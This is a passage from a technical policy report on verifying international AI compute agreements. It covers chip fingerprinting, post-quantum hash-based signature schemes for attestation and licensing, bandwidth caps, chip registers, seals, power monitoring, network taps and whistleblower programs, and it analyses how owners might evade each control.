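A regulator could also test whether an owner has as much computing power as the registered chips should provide. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a GPU two random matrices to multiply within a time limit that an ordinary processor or a small GPU would be too slow to meet. The verifier can check the product with far less computation than the multiplication took.

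If a regulator sent large multiplications to 10,000 registered chips at once, a single server holding their computed keys could not keep up. Breaking RSA or elliptic curves would not help the owner pass, because the test uses neither. The test would expose an owner who had invented the chips or sold them, but not one who could forward the work to them in another country, because a few extra milliseconds would not be noticeable in a calculation lasting seconds. It also can't distinguish one H100 from another, so the owner could rent substitutes. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators of use, not as a safeguard against a determined adversary.

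### Attackers that nobody has tested

None of the three fingerprint studies tested whether someone could imitate a chip. The history of arbiter PUFs suggests this is the most important missing experiment, because those circuits also gave each chip its own answers, and researchers later learned to predict them. An owner could run Tee and Happel's program almost 11 million times a year on one chip and train a model on the results, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to imitate the chip.

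The tests also don't show whether a fingerprint lasts as long as the chip. Tee and Happel have not yet checked the effects of transport, restarts and temperature. Intel's hardening step shows that heat and voltage can permanently shift the differences a PUF depends on, so years of hard use might also shift them in a GPU. An owner who had swapped a chip could then blame the fingerprint mismatch on age.

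Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones could still face a new one. But the regulator can use a new program only if someone has already run it on the chip, so the manufacturer would have to prepare and run the secret programs before selling the chip. *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on identifying processors, describes hardware fingerprints as inherently less secure than dedicated security hardware, but cheaper and easier to use at scale.

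Fingerprints look more promising for inspections than for remote checks. An inspector beside the machine can load the program, watch it run and rule out a relay, so neither a small speed-up nor a stored map would help the owner much. The inspector needs only a distinctive, stable fingerprint. If Nvidia or a regulator recorded the fingerprints of H100s already in use before attackers could compute the chips' identity keys, inspectors could use the records to decide which chips should receive new post-quantum certificates.

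## The cost of hash-based signatures for frequent attestation

A new certificate is useful only if the chip has a post-quantum key for it to certify. A stateful hash-based key would be a cautious choice, but it can sign only a limited number of messages, so a chip that signs often could use it up. A chip that loses track of which one-time keys it has used could also reuse one, which could let an attacker forge messages.

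### Signing with chains of hashes

The one-bit scheme described earlier needs two secrets for every bit, or 512 for a 256-bit hash. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020) sets out NIST's rules for two more compact schemes, LMS and XMSS, which sign a whole digit at a time.

Suppose the hash of a chip's report is the number 73. The chip has one secret for each digit. It hashes each secret nine times in a row and publishes the two final values as its public key. To sign the 7, it hashes the first secret seven times and sends the result. The verifier hashes that value twice more and checks that the result matches the first published value. To sign the 3, the chip hashes the second secret three times, and the verifier hashes the result six more times.

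Anyone who sees the value for 7 could hash it once to get the value for 8. The chip therefore also signs a checksum, which is the number of hashes left for the verifier. For 73, the checksum is (9 − 7) + (9 − 3) = 8, which the chip writes as 08 and signs with two more chains. Changing 73 to 83 would lower the checksum to 07, and the attacker would have to run the hash function backward to sign that.

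The checksum doesn't help if the chip uses the same secrets twice. Suppose it signs 73 and later 28, which also has a checksum of 08. An attacker now has the first chain from position 2 onward and the second from position 3 onward, which is enough to sign both digits of 46. The checksum of 46 is also 08, so the attacker already has the values for it. The attacker then only has to reword a false report until its hash is 46. A real hash has many more digits, so the search takes much longer, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it is still feasible.

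Real schemes usually write the hash in base 16, which takes 64 digits plus 3 for the checksum. The 67 values total 2,144 bytes. LMS can also use base 256, which needs only 34 values, but each chain then has 255 hashes instead of 15.

### A tree of one-time keys

A Merkle tree combines many one-time keys, and its top hash serves as the chip's long-term public key. A tree of height *h* has 2<sup>*h*</sup> leaves, one for each one-time key, so it can sign 2<sup>*h*</sup> messages. Every signature includes the number of the leaf it used and the *h* hashes that connect that leaf to the top, as in a log's inclusion proof. At height 20, an LMS signature is about 2,800 bytes in base 16 and 1,800 in base 256.

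If a regulator wants a signed report every ten minutes for five years, the chip must sign

6 × 24 × 365 × 5 = 262,800 reports

NIST allows LMS trees with heights of 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25. Each leaf can sign only one report, so a device that reports every ten minutes would use up the 32,768 leaves of a height-15 tree in 227 days. A height-20 tree has 1,048,576 leaves and would last almost 20 years. Reporting every minute for that long would require height 25.

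The chip has to compute the whole tree before it knows its public key. At height 20 in base 16, this takes about a billion hashes. Slides from NIST describe a server processor that computes about 11 million hashes a second. It would need a minute and a half in base 16 and 14 minutes in base 256, and the small security processor in an AI chip might be much slower. The tree fills 67 megabytes, but its hashes are public, so the chip can store them on the host computer. An owner who altered them would only make the signatures invalid.

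Shortening the hashes to 192 bits would reduce an LMS signature to about 1,100 bytes. However, Cooper and colleagues note that a signer with the enormous computing power needed for about 2<sup>96</sup> attempts could then prepare two messages that share one signature. This makes the shorter hashes poorly suited to statements between rival governments.

### How a chip loses count

The chip must store which leaf to use next, and that record must survive a power cut. Cooper and colleagues describe a common failure in which the software sends the new leaf number to memory, but the memory delays saving it. If the chip releases its signature and loses power before the number is saved, it restarts with the old number and signs a different report with the same leaf.

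NIST therefore requires the signing device to save the next leaf number permanently before it releases a signature. The device must also be dedicated hardware with strong physical protection, generate its own keys, and never export them, even in encrypted form. Restoring an old backup would bring back an old leaf number, and two copies of a key would both use the same leaves. *Hash-based Signatures* (Wiggers, 2026), a draft guide for internet engineers, adds that cloning a virtual machine has the same effect.

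The H100 could easily reuse one-time signing keys, because it recomputes its attestation key after every full reset. If it derived an LMS tree the same way without recording which leaves it had used, it would start again at the first leaf after each reset. A permanent counter shared by every tree the chip derives would prevent this.

A counter that burned one antifuse per signature would need 262,800 antifuses. Wiggers describes a method that needs fewer because each antifuse reserves a group of leaves. If each group had 128 leaves, 8,192 antifuses would cover a tree of height 20. A power cut would waste the rest of the current group, but the chip could lose power three times a day for five years without running out of leaves. Petrie points out that antifuses need an external high-voltage supply, which an attacker might disable, so the chip should confirm that each antifuse has burned before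 signing.

A two-level tree needs even fewer writes. At startup, the chip creates a small random tree in working memory and signs its top hash with one leaf of a permanent tree. A power cut erases the small tree and its secrets, so the chip can't reuse them. Only the permanent tree needs a counter that survives power loss. If both trees have height 10, five years of reports use up 257 small trees and leave 767 for restarts. Each signature grows to about 5,000 bytes because it contains two one-time signatures.

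### Owners who reset the counter

Unlike most signers, a chip's owner may want a leaf to be used twice. If the chip stores the leaf number in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, request a report, restore the copy and request a different report. The chip signs both reports with the same leaf, and the two signatures help the owner forge a third. This attack doesn't need a quantum computer, so a badly protected stateful key could be weaker today than the elliptic-curve key it replaced.

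Verifiers can limit the damage from reused leaves by checking leaf numbers. Wiggers notes that anyone who has all of a signer's signatures can spot a repeated number. The owner would keep the duplicate reports private, but a regulator that accepted each leaf number only once would get at most one false report per reused leaf. To fake a year of reports sent every ten minutes, the owner would have to make the chip reuse 52,560 leaves in advance. A script could do that if the memory were easy to restore, so the regulator would still need a counter that the owner cannot turn back.

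An attacker can also use up the leaves by requesting reports. At ten requests a second, a customer renting the chip could exhaust a tree of height 20 in 29 hours, after which the chip could never prove its identity again. The chip's owner could do the same and blame the customer.

The chip could sign at most once every ten minutes. To serve several verifiers at once, it could build a Merkle tree from all the nonces received in that time and sign only the top hash, so extra requests would not require extra signatures. Verifiers might wait up to ten minutes for a signature, but this would not weaken a location check that times the reply separately.

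### Two billion licenses a day

The authorizer in Petrie's off-switch design has a much larger budget to meet. With 1,000 blocks in each of a million chips, the 2 billion licenses a day add up over five years:

2,000,000,000 × 1,825 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> licenses

At 23,000 signatures a second, the largest standard LMS tree would run out of leaves in 24 minutes. XMSS can stack trees to a total height of 60, which provides more than enough leaves, but each signature would then take at least 8,392 bytes, and the authorizer would have to keep count of every signature it issues.

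The authorizer could instead sign each batch of licenses once. Twice a day, it would collect a nonce from every block, put the billion nonces and their allowances into a Merkle tree, and sign the top hash. Each license would consist of that signature and the 30 hashes that link the block's nonce to the top hash. The authorizer would need only 3,650 signatures in five years, well within the capacity of an LMS tree of height 15.

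A license for one block would be about 2,600 bytes, compared with 96 for an ECDSA signature on P-384. But if a chip had a thousand blocks in neighboring places in the tree, it could download the signature and 20 hashes for all of them, about 2.3 kilobytes in total, and compute the remaining hashes from its own nonces. A thousand separate ECDSA signatures would take 96 kilobytes.

Batching makes chips wait because the authorizer can't sign until it has the nonces. A chip that restarts with no allowance must wait for the next batch. More frequent batches would shorten the delay. A tree of height 15 has enough leaves for a batch every 80 minutes for five years, and a tree of height 20 has enough for one every two and a half minutes.

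Backing up the authorizer's key is harder. If the key is lost, every chip eventually stops, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted copies in several places. NIST's rules forbid such copies of stateful keys. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a two-level tree and generating the lower trees on separate devices. With lower trees of height 10, the authorizer could generate four on each of two devices, and either device could sign all 3,650 batches if the other failed.

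### Signatures that need no counter

SLH-DSA, NIST's stateless scheme, has so many leaves that the signer can pick one at random for each message. Each leaf is a key that stays secure even if the signer uses it a few times. Fluhrer and Dang (2024) explain in *Smaller Sphincs+* that NIST originally asked for schemes that could safely sign 2<sup>64</sup> messages per key. A device signing one message every ten minutes would take about 350 trillion years to reach that limit.

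This safety margin makes signing slow. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) measured 279 milliseconds per signature for the SLH-DSA version with the smallest signatures, and 0.185 milliseconds for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the lattice scheme. Signing Petrie's 2 billion daily licenses one by one would take about 6,500 processors with that version of SLH-DSA and five with ML-DSA-44.

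NIST has proposed smaller versions of SLH-DSA for signers that need fewer signatures. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) describes six versions limited to 2<sup>24</sup> (about 16.8 million) signatures per key. NIST published the draft in April 2026 and took comments until June 12. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

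The limit would allow one signature every ten seconds for five years. Exceeding it is also less dangerous than reusing an LMS leaf. According to the figures in *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets* (Fluhrer, 2026), the smallest version still has 112 bits of security after about 160 million signatures, nearly ten times the limit.

But signing takes even longer with these versions. Fluhrer counts 1.46 billion hashes per signature for the smallest version, or 307 million if the signer stores 4 kilobytes of the tree. On the server processor in NIST's slides, signing would take over two minutes, or about half a minute with the stored hashes. That delay would hardly matter to an authorizer that signs two batches a day, but a small processor inside a chip might not finish signing one report before the next was due.

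| Scheme | Signature size | Time to sign | Time to check | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | 96 bytes | Not measured | Not measured | No fixed limit |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 0.185 ms | 0.046 ms | No fixed limit |
| LMS, height 20, base 16 | About 2,800 bytes | About 0.05 ms with a stored tree | About 0.05 ms | 1,048,576 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest standard version | 7,856 bytes | 279 ms | 0.30 ms | 2<sup>64</sup> |
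| SLH-DSA, smallest draft version | 3,856 bytes | About 30 seconds with 4 kB stored | About 0.03 ms | 2<sup>24</sup> |

The times for LMS and the draft version are estimates based on the number of hashes, at 11 million hashes a second. The measured times come from *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains*, in which including an ECDSA signature with an ML-DSA one added about 0.02 milliseconds. The ECDSA signature probably used a 256-bit curve, since blockchains use those. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (2025) also compares its results with a 256-bit curve, not P-384.

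### The size of the circuit

Published post-quantum circuits have many more gates than the 9,000 Petrie gives for ECDSA on an unspecified curve. *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA* (Tomasi, Schöffel and colleagues, 2026) lists one SLH-DSA design with about 73,000 gates and another with 403,000. A complete ML-DSA system has 244,000. Putting a copy of the 73,000-gate design in each of 10,000 blocks would use about 3.7% of the H100's transistors, and doing the same with the ML-DSA system would use about 12%. With 1,000 blocks, the shares would be 0.4% and 1.2%.

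These figures probably overstate what a license check needs. A security block only checks signatures, but the listed designs also create keys and sign, and some include a general-purpose processor. Their designers also wanted speed, which takes area. The AES unit in Tomasi and colleagues' chip works out at about 56,000 gates, compared with 1,940 for Intel's compact circuit, though the larger unit also handles longer keys and decryption. A block that checks two licenses a day could use a very slow hash circuit. None of the listed designs shows how small such a circuit could be, and Tomasi and colleagues warn that differences in manufacturing and measurement make even the listed areas hard to compare.

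Energy use also varies with the hardware. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) found that signing with ML-DSA-44 used 19% to 24% more energy than ECDSA on older 32-bit Raspberry Pi models, but only 1.3% more on the Pi 4. SLH-DSA used far more energy on all of these models.

None of these tests used an AI accelerator, so they don't show how fast an H100's security processor can hash, how much protected memory it has left, or how many times it can update a counter before the memory wears out. Protecting a signing circuit against leaks like those in TPM-Fail would make it larger and slower, but the tests don't measure by how much on Nvidia's hardware. For stateful signatures, the most important unknown is whether the owner can reset the counter to an earlier value.

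### Matching schemes to mechanisms

| Task | Signer | Signatures in five years | Schemes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly firmware updates | Manufacturer | 20 | LMS, XMSS or SLH-DSA |
| Certificates for chips | Certificate authority | One per chip | SLH-DSA, or LMS with height 25 |
| Licenses in batches | Authorizer | 3,650 | LMS, XMSS or SLH-DSA |
| Licenses signed separately | Authorizer | 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> | ML-DSA |
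| Hourly signed tree heads | Log operator | 43,800 | LMS with height 20, or SLH-DSA |
| Reports every ten minutes | Chip | 262,800 | ML-DSA, or LMS with height 20 and a protected counter |

Firmware updates are the easiest case. The manufacturer signs rarely and in a controlled place, while the chip only checks signatures and needs no counter. Cooper and colleagues intended stateful schemes for this use, especially in devices that will last for decades and whose signature-checking code can't be changed. A license key printed in a circuit has the same requirements if the authorizer signs in batches.

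Attestation is the hardest case because the chip itself has to sign often, while held by someone who may want attestation to fail. ML-DSA needs no signature counter, but its security relies on lattice problems. A chip could combine ML-DSA with hash-based signatures by separating its identity key from its attestation key, as the H100 does. A hash-based identity key would sign only when the attestation key changed, perhaps 20 times in five years, so a few antifuses could keep count. An ML-DSA attestation key would sign the frequent reports. If lattice signatures were later broken, a firmware update could replace the attestation key, and the identity key could still certify the new one.

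## Controls that use physical limits and inspection

The repairs described so far replace a weak key with a stronger one. Other controls don't need a key for their main function, because they limit what a cable can carry, count chips, or question the people who run the chips. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Only the features inside the chips depend by design on the chips' own keys.

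### Limits on the connections between chips

Developers usually train several copies of a large model at once, each on its own group of chips. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that each has calculated. A group that answers users' questions only receives and sends text, so it doesn't need to exchange data with other groups. Slow connections between groups therefore hamper training but not ordinary use.

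*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth a group of chips needs for training and for answering users, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, at two bytes per parameter, each group must send 1.34 terabytes of gradients per step and receive as much. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 270 gigabytes a second in both directions combined. A group of 72 chips answering users needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

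The researchers also measured traffic between two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, the chips that preceded the H100. Ordinary training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Text generation used about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A threshold of 1 megabyte a second separated training from the other workloads.

They then tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which triggered the alarm. A trainer could have fitted bursts between the monitor's readings, which were 15 seconds apart, so a second alarm was set to go off if traffic exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour.

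The level of the cap matters more than this small test suggests. The US consultation mentioned earlier considered a limit just under 1 gigabyte a second. At that speed, sending DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take about 22 minutes, making ordinary training more than 100 times slower. But DiLoCo would need that exchange only once every 500 steps, or 83 minutes, so it would add only 27% to the training time. If DiLoCo works well for models this large, a cap at that level would barely slow a determined developer. At 1 megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than 15 days. A 72-chip group would need slightly more than that speed to serve users, but even at 10 megabytes a second each exchange would take 37 hours.

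The cap has other limitations. Loading a new model onto the chips exceeds the cap, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts. The cap might not stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text, or training that adjusts only a small fraction of the weights. An owner could also copy gradients onto drives and carry them between groups, so someone would have to monitor the room.

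In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed building such a limit into the product by selling chips in fixed sets. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner might avoid the restricted chip-to-chip links by routing data through the host processor. On Sarbakysh and Moskvin's servers, the link to the host could carry 32 gigabytes a second, so the limit must also cover the host's network ports. A few compromised chips could also relay averaged gradients between sets, which is much cheaper than tampering with every chip. Fixed sets also make it harder to replace broken chips.

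### Counting chips

A register lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors choose entries at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose an owner has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 200 of them, or 2%. The chance that 150 randomly chosen chips are all present is

(9,800/10,000) × (9,799/9,999) × … × (9,651/9,851) ≈ 0.047

The inspectors therefore find at least one gap about 95% of the time.

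The same 150 checks work just as well on a million chips if 2% are missing. But 2% of a million is 20,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 2,000 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 1,500 chips.

A missing chip does not prove cheating, because chips break and are sent away for repair. If an honest owner had sent away 1% of its chips, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them 78% of the time. Owners would have to report removals before the inspection and show where the chips had gone. Inspectors would also have to visit all of an owner's sites at the same time, or mark the chips they had seen, so that the owner could not show the same chip twice. Serial labels are easy to copy, but an inspector could also check a hardware fingerprint like Tee and Happel's.

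A register is useful only if it includes nearly every chip. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. Chips already sold are the hardest to include. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023 alone.

Limits on how many chips each company may buy are a poor substitute for a register. Tao Burga of IFP explains in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a 2025 US rule let a company in many countries receive 1,700 H100s a year without a license, although a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. Six shell companies could have bought 10,200 chips in a year. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 in less trusted countries, unless the chips had security features such as fixed sets. A smuggler would then need 50 companies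 to buy 10,000 chips without those features, but setting them up would still cost little compared with the $250 million price of the chips.

### Visits, seals and cameras

Inspectors can seal the server cabinets to learn whether anyone moves or rewires the chips between visits. A simple seal is a wire loop closed with a metal cap. The inspector photographs the random scratches on the cap and, at the next visit, checks that they match the photograph. Baker and colleagues also suggest tamper-evident cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses at nuclear sites, and visits during construction to look for hidden rooms.

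CNAS's first report suggests that chips that only reveal tampering, without preventing it, may be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. An inspection could show that someone had drilled into a chip, but not that someone had computed its private key elsewhere.

### Power, heat and satellite images

Training a large model uses a lot of electricity for weeks or months. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so infrared images can reveal a data center that does not appear on any list.

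A building's electricity meter cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Classifiers that also use network and chip measurements have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but only where the owner cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

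Baker and colleagues propose putting sensors closer to the chips and comparing the readings with the work the owner declares. Signs of undeclared work might include jobs that took longer than necessary, more power use than the declared jobs needed, or an unexpected pattern in the readings. Keeping errors small would require about one sensor per chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would miss more.

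They treat satellite images only as a supplement, since an owner can build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. But hiding a site can create other evidence. Few companies know how to build underwater data centers, for example, and their employees could report the project.

### Taps on network cables

A tap copies some of the data passing between chips, servers or racks, so a verifier can compare it with what the declared work should produce. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite two physical prototypes, from 2025 and 2026. A tap can reveal much more than a bandwidth cap, which measures only the amount of traffic. For example, a verifier could rerun a sample of users' questions and check that the declared model gives the recorded answers.

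The most informative taps would be between individual chips, but Baker and colleagues warn that the hardware there is often proprietary or shares a package with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. Taps farther away are easier to install but miss more of the traffic. The logging scheme by Cankaya and colleagues, described earlier, uses this more distant kind of tap.

A second difficulty is that a verifier can't interpret encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. If the chips agreed on that key by an elliptic-curve exchange that the tap also recorded, a verifier with a quantum computer could decrypt all the recorded traffic, including the model's weights. An owner would therefore want the recordings to stay in a machine that both sides guard, with only the results of the checks released.

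### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 such people and 18% with 20.

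The 1% figure is invented, and people who work together don't decide independently whether to inform, especially where a government punishes informants. But the comparison shows why a violator would keep the group small, and why automating AI research would weaken this control. Baker and colleagues suggest holding regular meetings between employees and verifiers, offering rewards, and letting employees see some of what their employer has declared. Interviews could also expose inconsistencies in what people say, even if they don't intend to reveal anything.

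Whistleblower programs need little new technology, so governments could start them long before they could redesign chips. Nobody knows how reliable they would be. Intelligence agencies can search without the suspect's cooperation, and a quantum computer might help them read more intercepted messages.

### Where the signatures return

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor was software running on the owner's machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable." They suggest improving it with hardware attestation of the traffic reports. If the attestation used RSA or elliptic curves, a forger with a quantum computer could report low traffic while training at full speed. A cap in firmware is also vulnerable if someone can forge the firmware's signature.

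A slow network link could enforce the cap instead. The old 10-megabit Ethernet standard carries at most 1.25 megabytes a second, close to the threshold in the experiment. If the only link out of a group of chips uses a connector that can work only at that speed, no signed message can make it faster. An inspector can trace the cables to check for other links.

O'Gara and colleagues' version of a fixed set of chips relies on a hardware root of trust to confirm that nobody has added chips. If their adjustable cap used elliptic-curve keys, someone who could forge signatures could admit outside chips or raise the cap. A set held together by the wiring on a shared board would avoid this risk, but the regulator could no longer adjust its size remotely.

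| Control | Version without a key | Version with a key | What a forger could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap | Slow connector | Firmware limit or signed traffic report | Raise the cap or hide traffic |
| Fixed set | Wiring on a shared board | Chips that authenticate one another | Add outside chips |
| Register | Inspector examines the chips | Chips report their identities remotely | Answer for missing chips |
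| Seal | Inspector compares it with a photograph | Electronic seal that sends signed reports | Hide an opening |
| Camera | Inspector collects the recording | Signed footage sent over a network | Send invented footage |
| Power meter | Inspector takes a reading | Networked meter with signed readings | Understate power use |
| Network tap | Cable to the inspectors' own recorder | Tap that signs its records | Substitute harmless traffic |
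| Whistleblowing | Meeting in person | Messages encrypted with a public key | Read messages and identify the sender |

Even a meter with a display may run firmware that the owner can replace, so an inspector should bring a separate instrument. Whistleblowing differs from the other controls because the danger is that the whistleblower will be exposed. A government could record encrypted reports today and decrypt them years later, when the sender may still be within its reach.

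Hidden keys also undermine the case for using several layers. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. But if the chips, taps, cameras and power sensors all sign with elliptic-curve keys, a quantum computer that can break such keys could defeat all of them.

Inspection equipment is easier to repair than an AI chip, because inspectors can replace a camera or meter without replacing the computers around it. The new devices could authenticate their readings with hash-based signatures or MACs. With MACs, the owner would want an independent copy of the data, because inspectors who share the key could forge readings.

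### Staff, secrecy and small sites

Keyless controls replace remote checks with in-person inspections. If finding and examining a chip takes ten minutes, a sample of 150 takes 25 hours, and the owner may have to shut down servers to expose the chips. Burga describes the US export-control bureau as chronically underfunded and understaffed. The bureau would have difficulty inspecting hundreds of foreign sites at random.

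Inspectors could also steal secrets or sabotage equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend that the owner's representatives accompany them, as in nuclear inspections, and that both sides examine the designs of any installed devices. A tap or sensor for every AI chip would require manufacturing and installing millions of devices. Using fewer would lower the cost but leave more room for undeclared work.

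Supporters can reply that treaties mainly need to control the largest training runs, which are the hardest to hide. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of that size needs a lot of equipment, electricity and staff, so a violator would have to evade several kinds of observation at once.

What counts as "large" will change, however. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a run that needs 4,000 chips today will need 500 in three years. Owners can also divide the work among small sites. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computation can hold indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defenses. They also note that a finished frontier model might be dangerous even when it runs on only a few chips. A bandwidth cap would not prevent this, because it is designed to allow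 inference.

Physical controls are therefore well suited to a temporary agreement on frontier training, but much less suited to finding small numbers of smuggled chips or preventing misuse of a finished model.

### What observers can establish without a trusted chip

Electricity use sets an upper limit on how much computation a site has done. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At the rate assumed earlier, 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours in the chips alone. An H100 site that used only 1 gigawatt-hour in a year could not have completed such a run. The observers would have to check for generators and unmetered cables, and lower the energy estimate if the site had more efficient chips.

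The meter could not rule out the run at a large site, because ten thousand H100s at full power use about 5 gigawatt-hours in a month. Observers could still rule it out if inspectors confirmed that the chips were in groups of 72, with only 10-megabit cables between groups, and if seals and cameras showed that nobody had changed the wiring or carried drives from one group to another. A single group would need 11 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the cables are too slow for the groups to combine their work by any method tested so far.

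Inspectors who measured power and traffic still would not know which model the chips were running or what users were asking it. A permitted model and a forbidden one of the same size can use the same amount of power and produce the same amount of traffic.
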